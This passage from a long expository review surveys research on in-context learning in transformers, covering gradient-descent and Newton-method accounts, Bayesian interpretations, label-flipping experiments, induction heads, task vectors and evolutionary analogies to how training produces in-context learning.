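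*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) went further and argued that deep transformers learn a second-order method. Gradient descent is a first-order method because it uses only the slope of the loss. A second-order method also uses the curvature, which indicates how far to go before the slope changes much.

The earlier example shows the difference. The least-squares slope is $\sum_i x_i y_i$ divided by $\sum_i x_i^2$, or 10 divided by 5. Iterative Newton, the second-order method that Fu and colleagues used for comparison, avoids the division. It improves an estimate $m$ of 1/5 with the update $m \leftarrow 2m - 5m^2$, then multiplies $m$ by 10 to get the slope. If $m$ starts at 0.1, the first prediction for the query 3 is 3, the same as after one step of gradient descent with $\eta = 0.2$. The table compares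 the two methods from that point on.

| Further updates | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 5.63 | 5.98 |
| 4 | 5.81 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, while Newton's method squares the error, measured as a fraction of the correct answer. With Newton's method, an error of 1/2 therefore falls to 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256.

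Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with the same set-up as Garg and colleagues. They then fitted a new output step to each layer in turn to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. Each layer from about the third to the ninth improved the predictions as much as three updates of Newton's method would. Gradient descent would have needed exponentially more steps to match the improvement from each successive layer, and hundreds of steps to match some single layers.

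In a second test, the inputs had a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, because a learning rate small enough for the high-variance directions is far too small for the others. Newton's method needed about 21 steps, and the transformer's 12 layers were enough. The directions also changed at random with each prompt, so the network had to compute the curvature from the examples in the prompt. Fixed step sizes stored in the weights, like those in Ahn and colleagues' single layer, would not have worked.

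This is a convincing case against plain gradient descent at one step per layer. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not single out Newton's method, since another second-order method matched the layers similarly. They also mention a later finding that a variant of gradient descent can reach the same speed by approximating the inverse indirectly. The two sides therefore agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both find that deep networks correct for curvature, and whether to call the result improved gradient descent or a second-order method is partly a choice of name. Fu and colleagues compared predictions at each layer, a stricter test than comparing final answers, but matching predictions do not prove that the activations contain Newton's estimate of the inverse.

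The result is also an example of an inner loop that works differently from the outer one. Fu and colleagues trained their network with hundreds of thousands of small first-order updates, and it learned a procedure that solves a new problem from a few dozen examples in one pass.

The architecture matters too. Fu and colleagues gave the same training to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps only a limited summary. The LSTM's errors were much higher than the transformer's, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. The researchers suggest that the transformer does better because attention lets it access every earlier example. On this task, then, a transformer's context holds a complete record of the examples, unlike most people's memory of their own lives.

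### Choosing a method to suit the examples

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether one transformer can choose a method by looking at the data, as a statistician does, when nothing in the prompt names the right method. In one experiment they trained a network on a mixture of regression problems with different amounts of noise. Ridge regression, a version of least squares that pulls the coefficients towards zero, suits noisy data, and more noise requires a stronger pull. The network came close to the best possible ridge regression at two noise levels, 0.1 and 0.5. No ridge regression with a single fixed pull could do this, and networks trained on only one noise level did worse on the other.

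Another network was given some problems with continuous outputs and some with only two possible labels. After 40 examples, it did as well as least squares on the continuous problems and as well as logistic regression, a standard method for two-way classification, on the two-label problems.

Bai and colleagues also proved that a transformer could make such choices in at least two ways. It could check whether all the example outputs are 0 or 1, and use logistic regression if they are. A single attention layer with six heads (attention operations that run in parallel) is enough for this check. Or it could run several methods on some of the examples, see which predicts the remaining examples best, and use that one for the query. The experiments show that trained networks choose well, but don't establish whether they use either of these mechanisms.

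This result goes beyond fitting coefficients because the context also determines which method the network uses to learn. The available methods all come from training, however, and Bai and colleagues trained the network on both kinds of problem.

### The Bayesian account

There is another way to describe the same networks, which says nothing about steps or layers. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about which functions are likely, and revises it in the light of the examples. For the query it averages the predictions of all the possible functions, giving more weight to those that were likely to begin with and that fit the examples. If $f$ stands for a possible function, the prediction is

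$$\hat{y} = \int f(x_q)\; p(f \mid D)\, df$$

When researchers train a network to minimise squared error on prompts from some distribution, no predictor can do better on average than the Bayesian predictor with that distribution as its prior. Bai and colleagues likewise call the Bayesian error a lower limit for any in-context learner. A well-trained network should therefore make predictions close to the Bayesian ones, whatever it computes internally.

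Xie and colleagues had applied this idea to language in 2021, before any of the regression experiments. In their account, each training document has a hidden theme or format, and a model must infer it to predict the next word. Given a prompt with several examples, the model infers what they have in common. Bai and colleagues say the account explains how in-context learning can work even though prompts are formatted differently from training documents. They add that the trained transformers in Xie and colleagues' tests on artificial sequences behaved much like an ideal Bayesian predictor.

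For linear functions, the Bayesian prediction turns out to be a familiar one. Suppose that the prior for the slope is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the outputs contain noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The Bayesian estimate of the slope is then

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2}$$

which is ridge regression with a pull of strength $\sigma^2$. Without noise it is simply least squares. The finding that a network matches least squares therefore supports the Bayesian account and the algorithmic one equally.

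The earlier example shows how easily the two learners can make the same prediction. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a noise variance of 5, the Bayesian slope is 10 divided by 10, or 1, so the prediction for the query 3 is 3. A single step of gradient descent with $\eta = 0.2$ also gives 3. The Bayesian learner gives the examples less weight because it assumes they are noisy, while gradient descent has stopped early, but this prompt can't distinguish them. Other prompts can. With the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6) and the same query, the gradient step predicts 6 and the Bayesian learner predicts 4.

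The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts are compatible, because the Bayesian one describes which answer is best given what training has made likely, and the algorithmic ones describe how a network might compute it. Akyürek and colleagues found that their networks came closer to the Bayesian answer as they grew wider and deeper. A small network may fall short of that answer because it has too few layers to finish the computation.

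In the Bayesian account, whether a model learns from its prompt or only recognises a task depends on its prior. If the prior contains a short list of tasks, inference picks one from the list, which is recognition. If it covers a continuous range of functions, inference can arrive at a function that never occurred in training, which can reasonably be called learning. Garg and colleagues' network, trained on 10,000 functions, behaved in the second way. A strict Bayesian whose prior contained only those functions would have done badly on new ones, but the network generalised as if any list of coefficients were possible. Whether this happens depends on how varied the training tasks are.

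### Invented tasks, simplified attention and matched training

These experiments show that a transformer can learn something new while its weights stay fixed, and that ordinary training can produce such a transformer. The second premise of the context-as-lifetime view could therefore be true. But the tasks are very different from anything a person learns. Every prompt has the same layout, every example is relevant, and one simple formula generates all the outputs. The examples are also independent of each other, and least squares gives the same answer whatever their order, whereas people often have to learn things in sequence, such as arithmetic before algebra.

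The clearest results also use simplified attention. The exact match with gradient descent and Ahn and colleagues' proofs both depend on leaving out the softmax. When von Oswald and colleagues put it back, a single layer with one attention head could no longer match a step of gradient descent. A second head partly cancelled the distortion, but the match was still worse than without the softmax. The construction also assumes that each token holds both an input and its output, whereas in text these are normally separate. A two-layer network solved this by using its first layer to copy each output next to its input, leaving only the second layer for learning. The experiments by Garg and colleagues and Fu and colleagues, and some of those by Bai and colleagues, used standard attention, but their evidence about the algorithm comes mostly from comparing predictions.

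Above all, the researchers trained each network on the same family of tasks that they used to test it. The network that Garg and colleagues trained to learn small neural networks did show some sign of wider ability, because it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples. But it learned them more slowly than least squares would, and linear functions are closely related to the functions it had trained on. Language models train on text that nobody has arranged into regression problems, and GPT-3 has about 18,000 times as many weights as Garg and colleagues' network. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, and Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models do anything comparable.

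## What pretrained language models do with examples in a prompt

GPT-3's behaviour is harder to interpret than that of the networks in the regression experiments. If a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", GPT-3 labels the next review fairly well. It may learn from the examples how to judge a review. But it read many reviews in training, so it may use the examples only to identify which of its existing abilities to apply.

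### Task recognition and task learning

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate these possibilities. Task recognition means identifying a task from the examples and then answering from what training put in the weights. Task learning means picking up a link between inputs and labels that training did not supply. If a model only recognises tasks, it makes no use of which label goes with which input. In symbols, with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, its answer to a new case $x_q$ satisfies

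$$p\big(y \mid x_q, \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) = p\big(y \mid x_q, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}\big)$$

On the right-hand side, the inputs and the labels are two separate lists, so shuffling the labels would not change this model's answers. It would ruin the answers of a model that was learning from the pairs.

Only task learning supports the context-as-lifetime view. A model that only recognises a task is like a moth flying towards a scent it has never smelled before. The scent triggers an inherited behaviour, and the moth learns nothing from it.

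### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) reported the first large test in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They ran each model in two ways, either predicting the label from the input or scoring each label by how well it predicted the input, which made 12 set-ups. Each prompt contained 16 examples, with either correct or randomly chosen labels.

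Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A random label is correct half the time when there are two options, so Min and colleagues also tested nine of the datasets with only wrong labels. With only wrong labels, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice questions. Its classification performance fell by nearly 10% but was still better than with no examples.

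Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label. The examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were available, as one would expect from task recognition.

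But random labels contain no rule, so this experiment could not show whether the models would have learned one. Testing that requires labels that are wrong in a consistent way.

### Flipped and abstract labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in six two-way classification tasks, so that every favourable review in the prompt was labelled "negative". They graded the answers against the original labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its usual score, a model that guessed would score 50%, and a model that followed the examples perfectly would score close to zero.

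With 16 examples of each class, flipping the labels lowered the score of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, from 90.3% to 22.5%. The largest GPT-3 fell only to about 50%, and the smallest models' scores hardly changed. OpenAI had not published the size of text-davinci-002, so its result could reflect other differences in training. Google's three PaLM models are a better test of size because they had the same training data, and the larger ones also followed flipped labels more often. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same pattern in other model families.

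Instruction tuning, a form of post-training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest version, but worse at following flipped labels. When the labels in the prompt were flipped, PaLM's score against the original labels fell as low as 31% without instruction tuning, but never clearly below 50% with it. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reversed this loss of ability by training instruction-tuned models on arbitrary labels, although none of the training examples had flipped labels. How far a context can override a model's weights therefore depends partly on how the model was post-trained.

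Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets, using GPT-3 and two families of open models. To isolate recognition, they labeled the examples at random. To isolate learning, they removed all description of the task, replaced the labels with symbols such as 0 and 1, and changed which symbol stood for which class from one prompt to the next.

Scores with random labels were roughly the same for all model sizes and numbers of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With abstract symbols as labels, small models did poorly, but scores rose steeply with model size and the number of examples. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 did as well with symbols as with the correct words. The improvement was smaller on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from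 another.

This is good evidence that large models learn something from examples, but they learn little here. GPT-3 can already tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, so the examples only have to show that the task is to make this distinction and which symbol stands for each kind. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might work this out by mapping the examples back to concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

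The same model could learn that "1" means favourable but not that "negative" does, because "negative" already has a meaning in its weights. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones, even with as many examples as each experiment allowed.

### Tests since 2025

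More recent results with flipped labels are mixed. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. On two sets of reviews, eight flipped examples reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from above 90% to 47% and 48%, which is about chance. Krishna Kumar concludes that examples cannot redefine labels for models of this size. But eight examples are few, and Wei and colleagues used four times as many. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion weights learned flipped labels on tasks that require understanding a supplied text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model flipped its labels for financial news, but needed substantially more examples to do so than to take on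 a persona.

Models can also fail to learn flipped labels when the rule is very simple. In one task from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), models judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, they struggled to learn the task from examples in the prompt alone, and fine-tuning worked much better. Nobody seems to have published a flipped-label test of the strongest models of 2026.

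Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task that is harder to explain as recognition. Each prompt gives new invented words and the new endings they take for "small", "big", "one" and "many". If "big" adds *-or* and "one" adds *-um*, then the "big one" form of *zud* is *zud-or-um*. The prompt shows three of the four combinations and asks for the fourth, such as the "big many" form of *wug*, where "many" adds *-nak*. The correct answer is *wug-or-nak*, but a model that copied the endings of the most similar example would write *wug-or-um*.

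Of 17 open models, eight strongly preferred the correct answer, six strongly preferred the copied one, and three were in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule. The correct word is not in the prompt and is very unlikely to have been in the training text, so the eight successful models must have built it from the information in the prompt. Their general ability to combine endings presumably came from training, but we would expect a learner shaped by an outer loop to have abilities of that kind.

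Models also appear to take in more from a context than they can use. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave models a long list of the words that a random walk passed through. In four open models, with 4 to 27 billion weights, the activations for words on neighbouring squares became more alike as the list went on. The models had encoded the layout of the grid, and they could reliably continue the walk. They did much worse when they had to give the next word in a separate reply, after a few intervening tokens.

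In a harder test, examples paired each word with the word two squares below it, and the models had to give the word two squares below a new one. They got about 40% right on a grid of 16 squares. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models got more than 75% right, so their main difficulty was using the layout they had worked out for themselves. Commercial reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, had some success but were unreliable. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a similar weakness in two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which made limited use of a teacher's comments on their attempts at hard problems.

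### Induction heads

Researchers have also looked inside models for the parts that use the examples. The best-known is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues drew attention to its importance in 2022. Suppose that a story mentions "Ilka Vorn" and later reaches "Ilka" again, and that each name is a single token. The mechanism has four steps:

1. At "Vorn", a head in an earlier layer copies information about the preceding token, "Ilka", into the activations.
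2. At the second "Ilka", the induction head's query matches the key at "Vorn", because that key now contains information about "Ilka".
3. Attention therefore goes mostly to "Vorn", and the head copies its value to the current position.
4. The copied value raises the probability that the next token is "Vorn".

This works for names that never occurred in training, so it is a simple way to learn from context. It helps less with labelled reviews. If every label follows a colon, the head at the last colon attends to all the earlier labels, "positive" and "negative" alike. This makes both labels more probable than other words but does not select the right one.

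Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that in classification, induction heads mostly help a model recognise the set of possible labels rather than choose the correct one. They gave every attention head in open models with 3 to 34 billion weights two scores. The recognition score measured how much of the head's output pointed towards the label words in general, and the learning score measured how far the output favoured the correct label over the others. Mostly different heads scored highest on each. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average in about the top 20% for recognition, but only around the middle for learning. The heads that picked out the correct label attended more to the review being classified.

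The two abilities rely mostly on different attention heads. But in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

Copying by a few heads does not explain the results with invented words either. Yang, Guo and colleagues disabled the heads that most favoured the copied answer. This made that answer less probable, but the models that had preferred it still did. The researchers also trained a small model with a penalty that almost stopped ten such heads from attending to the misleading ending. The model still never produced the correct word, so it could not combine the endings even with much of the copying removed.

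### Task vectors and function vectors

Hendel et al. (2023) and Todd et al. (2023) showed that a single vector can reproduce much of the effect of a set of examples. Suppose a prompt pairs several words with their opposites. The researchers run the model on this prompt and extract a vector from its activations. They then run the model on a new word with no examples and insert the vector into the activations partway through. The model tends to give the opposite of the new word, as if the examples were in the prompt. Hendel et al. called this a task vector. Todd et al. built theirs from the outputs of selected attention heads and called it a function vector.

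This fits task recognition well, because a vector that makes the model give opposites does not need to contain the opposites themselves, which the weights already supply. Yang, Cho and Inoue found that the outputs of recognition heads make effective task vectors because they move the activations towards the possible labels, a shift that is missing when the model has no examples.

But a vector can also contain new information from the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, recovered regression coefficients that a network had estimated from the prompt by examining its activations. So finding a task vector doesn't show whether the model recognised the task or learned it. To tell which, researchers need to know whether the model could already do, from its weights alone, what the vector makes it do.

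### Comparing a prompt with fine-tuning

In 2022, Dai and colleagues argued that full-sized language models also perform gradient descent as they process a prompt. They claimed that examples in the prompt change a model's activations in the same way as fine-tuning its own weights on those examples. This is a stronger claim than von Oswald and colleagues' finding that a small transformer fits a simple function in its activations.

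Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the evidence with the same kind of model, which had 1.3 billion weights. One measure uses the output of an attention layer at the last token under three conditions. Let $h_0$ be the output without examples, $h_C$ the output with examples in the context, and $h_F$ the output after fine-tuning on the examples. The similarity is

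$$\cos\left(h_C - h_0,\; h_F - h_0\right)$$

averaged over the layers. It is 1 if the context and fine-tuning move the activations in the same direction, and 0 if the directions are unrelated.

Dai and colleagues scaled all three vectors to the same length before subtracting, which can create similarity where there is none. After the scaling, $h_0$ no longer cancels out completely, so both differences contain part of it. Deutch and colleagues showed that two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as $h_0$, would have a similarity score of 0.25.

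They also ran the comparison, without the scaling, on untrained networks, which could not learn from a context. On four of five datasets, the untrained network scored at least as high as the trained one. On a set of film reviews, for instance, it scored 0.18 and the trained network 0.17. A high score on this measure is therefore poor evidence that a network acquired a learning algorithm in training. A second measure, based on attention patterns, gave mixed results. The trained network scored 0.31 on one dataset and the untrained one 0.05, but the scores were closer on the other four.

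The comparison with fine-tuning also has a structural problem. When a transformer processes a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. In fine-tuning, the change to an early layer also depends on the weights of later layers, because they affect the loss. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's own prediction. This raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, but these values are still low.

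Shen and colleagues also objected in 2023 that a language model's answers depend on the order of the examples, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. This objection is less damaging, because gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order, and Dai and colleagues used that version. Neither critique rules out that some layers of a language model fit a small internal function, as the regression networks did.

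### A context as a temporary weight change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, a paper they revised in June 2026, take a different approach. In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small feed-forward network, which begins by multiplying it by a matrix of weights $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token without the context, and $a'$ the output with it. Dherin and colleagues showed that the context has the same effect on the feed-forward network as adding

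$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

to the weights, because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = W a'$. This is the smallest change to $W$ that has the effect. It is also a very simple one, a matrix of rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single vector.

Suppose that $W$ is the single row $(3, 1)$, and that the context changes the attention output from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$. Multiplying by $W$ now gives 5 instead of 3. Without the context, the weights $(5, 1)$ would also give 5, so $\Delta W$ is $(2, 0)$. A longer version of the proof covers complete transformers with many layers. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer network trained on regression, and the results with the context and with the changed weights differed by about a millionth.

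The result is exact, but the model's weights do not change. $\Delta W$ describes different weights that would have given the same output without the context, and no part of the network computes or stores it. $\Delta W$ also depends on the token. Suppose another token has an attention output of $(0, 1)$ without the context and $(1, 1)$ with it. The correct result is 4, but the altered weights $(5, 1)$ applied to $(0, 1)$ give 1, the same as if there had been no context. This token therefore needs a different $\Delta W$. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces a single set of weights for all inputs.

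Dherin and colleagues also show that, as a model reads one token after another, the successive changes have the form of gradient descent. This sounds like the claim that Dai and colleagues made, but any series of changes can have this form. Take a single weight $w$ that changes by some amount $g$. With step size $\eta$, that change is a step of gradient descent on the loss

$$L(w) = -\frac{g}{\eta}\,w$$

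since the slope of this loss is $-g/\eta$. The formula works whether the change makes the model's answers better or worse, because the loss is constructed from the change itself. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that the equivalence holds for any prompt, even one that contains no task, and for a network with random weights.

To show that a model is running a useful learning rule, researchers need a loss defined independently of the implied change, such as the error on new cases of the task. Dherin and colleagues offer some such evidence. The implied change is exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error when attention is simplified and the weights are suitably chosen, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied changes reduced the error on new cases about as fast as fine-tuning on the same examples, and in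 a similar direction. But these networks were again trained for the task. For models trained on ordinary text, the experiments with abstract labels and invented words are better evidence, because they test whether a model can apply what it read to a new case.

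## Which training conditions produce in-context learning

If training is the counterpart of evolution, it should produce models that learn from context under conditions similar to those in which evolution produces animals that learn. Biologists' general rule is that evolution favours flexible individuals when the environment varies and reliable cues indicate its current state. It favours fixed traits when the environment stays the same, because flexibility then brings no benefit and may reduce fitness. Researchers can test whether the same rule holds for transformers by changing the training data.

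### Water fleas and fruit flies

Phenotypic plasticity is the ability of one genotype (an individual's set of genes) to produce different bodies or behaviours in different surroundings. The water flea *Daphnia* grows a protective helmet and a tail spine if it detects chemicals that its predators release. Without the chemicals, a flea with identical genes grows neither and saves the energy. The cue changes the outcome without changing the genes, much as a prompt changes a transformer's output without changing its weights. However, plasticity is broader than learning. The flea inherits both body plans and the chemical only selects one, as in task recognition.

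In genetic assimilation, a trait that at first needs a cue comes to appear without it. Conrad Waddington demonstrated this in fruit flies in 1953. He exposed pupae to heat, and some of them developed wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies, and eventually had a line whose wings lacked cross-veins even without the heat. The usual explanation is that selection brought together gene variants that made this wing pattern more likely, until the heat was no longer necessary. The equivalent would be a transformer that at first needs examples in its prompt to do a task, and later does the task from its weights.

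Biologists have tested the rule directly less than one might expect. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* compares fruit flies in predictable and unpredictable temperatures, and reports that no earlier experiment had separated plastic responses to different patterns of variation from evolved ones.

### Stability and cues in a small transformer

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested the rule on a four-layer transformer. They varied environmental stability (how much the task stays the same from one training step to the next) and cue reliability (how well a prompt's examples show what the task is).

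In their first task, the network sees ten points from a sine wave and has to predict the wave's height at another position. Random noise in the ten heights makes the cues less reliable. The wave's amplitude and phase, written together as $\theta_t$ at training step $t$, change according to

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_t$$

where $\tilde\theta_t$ is a new random amplitude and phase. With $\alpha = 0$ every step brings an unrelated wave, and with $\alpha = 1$ the wave never changes.

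The second task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets. Each character has a label, 0 or 1. The prompt shows two labelled images, one of which shows the same character as the query, so the network can either copy the label from the prompt or use the one it learned in training. Ku and colleagues made the cues less reliable by mislabelling some of the images in the prompt. They made the environment less stable by randomly flipping each character's label between training steps, with $\alpha$ again running from 0 to 1.

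To find out which source a trained network relied on, they gave it prompts that contradicted the current training task. Let $E_C$ be the network's error if the prompt is right, and $E_W$ its error if the training task is right. The preference score is

$$S = \frac{E_W}{E_C + E_W}$$

The score is near 1 when the network follows the context and near 0 when it follows its weights. Suppose a prompt implies a height of 1, the training wave has a height of 0 at the same place, and the network predicts 0.9. The squared error is 0.01 relative to the prompt's height and 0.81 relative to the training wave's, so the score is about 0.99.

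After 50,000 training steps, the results mostly agreed with the biological rule. Networks relied on the prompt when the task changed often and the cues were reliable, and they shifted to relying on their weights as $\alpha$ approached 1. With the characters, this shift was sharp and happened only at high $\alpha$. Below about $\alpha = 0.95$, cue reliability mattered far more than stability.

At $\alpha = 0.95$, a character's label flips about once every 40 steps. Each step contains 128 prompts, so the network labels each character only about three times between flips, which leaves little time to store the label. At $\alpha = 0.999$, it labels each character about 160 times between flips.

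The sine-wave result is harder to interpret because the formula for $\theta_t$ also makes the waves more alike. It averages each new wave with the previous one, so at $\alpha = 0.8$ the spread of amplitudes and phases settles at a third of its value at $\alpha = 0$. A network could therefore do fairly well by storing one average wave, even if the task kept changing. The character task does not have this problem, since a flipped label is still either 0 or 1.

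The one exception to the rule was that networks kept copying the labels in the prompt when these were always correct, even if the labels never changed during training. Evolutionary theory predicts that plasticity will disappear in a stable environment because maintaining it takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that maintaining in-context learning may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorising 1,623 labels may be too hard.

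The tasks also differed in which strategy came first. With fixed labels, networks began by copying from the prompt and gradually came to rely on their weights, a shift like the one in Waddington's flies. With sine waves at $\alpha = 0.8$, they relied first on their weights and later on the prompt. Ku and colleagues argue that a network first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. Learning to copy a label is easier than memorising all of them, but memorising one wave is easier than learning to fit a new wave to ten points.

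They measured this difficulty as the total loss over training in conditions where only one of the strategies could work. Copying had the lower total for characters and in-weight learning had the lower total for waves, as they expected. They then reduced the number of characters to 100, which made memorising easier. Networks now relied on their weights at first and switched to copying from the prompt later, which is good evidence that difficulty determines the order.

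The version published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports the same main results as the May 2025 preprint. Its main addition is the measurement of difficulty. A misprint in one of its headings describes stable environments as favouring in-context learning, but the text beneath it reports the opposite.

### Why ordinary text favours learning from context

Language has several of the features that favour in-context learning in these experiments. A rare name may occur twenty times in one document and never in most others, so the context is more useful than the weights for predicting it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues had already tested such features with Omniglot in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Their 12-layer transformer saw eight labelled images and had to label a ninth. Each character kept the same label throughout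 training, so the network could have memorised every label. To test in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to characters that were absent from training.

In-context learning became stronger when more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character in the query also appeared three times in the context. It also became stronger with more characters (from 100 up to 1,600), several possible labels per character, and more variation among the drawings of each character. Most of these changes made in-weight learning worse. Two older types of network trained on the same data never did better than chance at in-context learning.

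A language model needs both to memorise and to learn from context, and Chan and colleagues got one network to do both by making some characters much more common than others. The characters followed a Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the item at rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^s$. With $s = 1$, the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. At this value the network memorised the ten most common characters and could still learn new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1. The researchers call the match a coincidence and expect the best value to depend on how the network trains, but it is plausible that language models similarly benefit from memorising common words and using context to handle the many rare ones.

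### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps with nearly the same set-up in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, and found that in-context learning appeared and then faded. In-weight learning slowly replaced it while the training loss continued to fall. The fading is surprising because every training sequence was bursty, so copying from the context would always have given the right answer.

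Making the network deeper did not prevent in-context learning from fading. More characters slowed the fading, as did a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. The fading also occurred when Singh and colleagues replaced the images with the vectors that LLaMA language models use to represent tokens. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, seemed to prevent the fading.

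These results raise a doubt about the exception that Ku and colleagues found, because their networks trained for only 50,000 steps and the preference for copying reliable labels might have faded with more training. A transformer may eventually lose a useless flexibility, but only slowly, because maintaining it takes few resources.

It is unclear whether large language models lose any in-context learning this way. Their training text is far more varied, and much of it is new to the model at each step. But developers often train small models for longer than usual because small models are cheaper to run, and Singh and colleagues warn that a falling training loss doesn't guarantee that in-context learning will persist.

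### A threshold in the variety of tasks

In-context learning can fade when a network has time to memorise the answers. A network might also memorise whole tasks and use the prompt only to choose between them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues tested for this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) by training transformers on a fixed list of linear functions with eight coefficients each and varying the length of the list.

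The ideal predictor for a listed function is a Bayesian learner whose prior contains only the list. If $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$th set of coefficients, $E_i$ its total squared error on the examples in the prompt and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, this learner estimates

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}\, w^{(i)}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

Suppose that the list contains only the slopes 1 and 4, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt gives (1, 2) and (2, 4). The true slope is 2, but the learner gives almost all the weight to 1, because its squared error is 5, compared with 20 for 4. For the query 3, it predicts 3. Ridge regression, which suits functions from the whole range, predicts about 5.7, close to the correct answer of 6.

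Networks trained on up to about 64 functions behaved like the first learner, doing very well on listed functions and badly on new ones. With longer lists, they came closer to ridge regression. The effect of extra training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below this threshold, more training on the same list made the network rely more on the list, while above it, more training made the network better at new functions.

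Memorising the list of training functions would have given the lowest loss at every list length. The networks above the threshold therefore learned to handle new functions by not quite reaching that minimum. Raventós and colleagues conclude that Bayesian inference over the training tasks can't fully explain in-context learning.

Larger networks needed more functions to reach the threshold, and weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduced the number needed. This may be because networks learn general procedures when storing separate answers is difficult. The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections, which may put a similar pressure on evolution. But nobody knows how to count the tasks in a language model's training text, so we can't use these results to work out whether a given model has reached the threshold for a given kind of task.

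### Selecting weights for what they can learn

None of these training methods rewards learning itself. Evolution comes closer, because an animal survives partly through what it has learned, while its offspring inherit only its genes. Midler and Vazquez (2026) imitated this in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In each generation, they fine-tuned every network in a population by gradient descent and scored it afterwards. They discarded the fine-tuned weights and made the next generation by adding random noise to the weights that the highest-scoring networks had started with.

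If $U(w)$ stands for the weights after fine-tuning from the starting weights $w$, and $L$ is the loss on the task, this outer loop looks for a $w$ that makes

$$L\big(U(w)\big)$$

small. Ordinary next-token training instead adjusts $w$ to reduce

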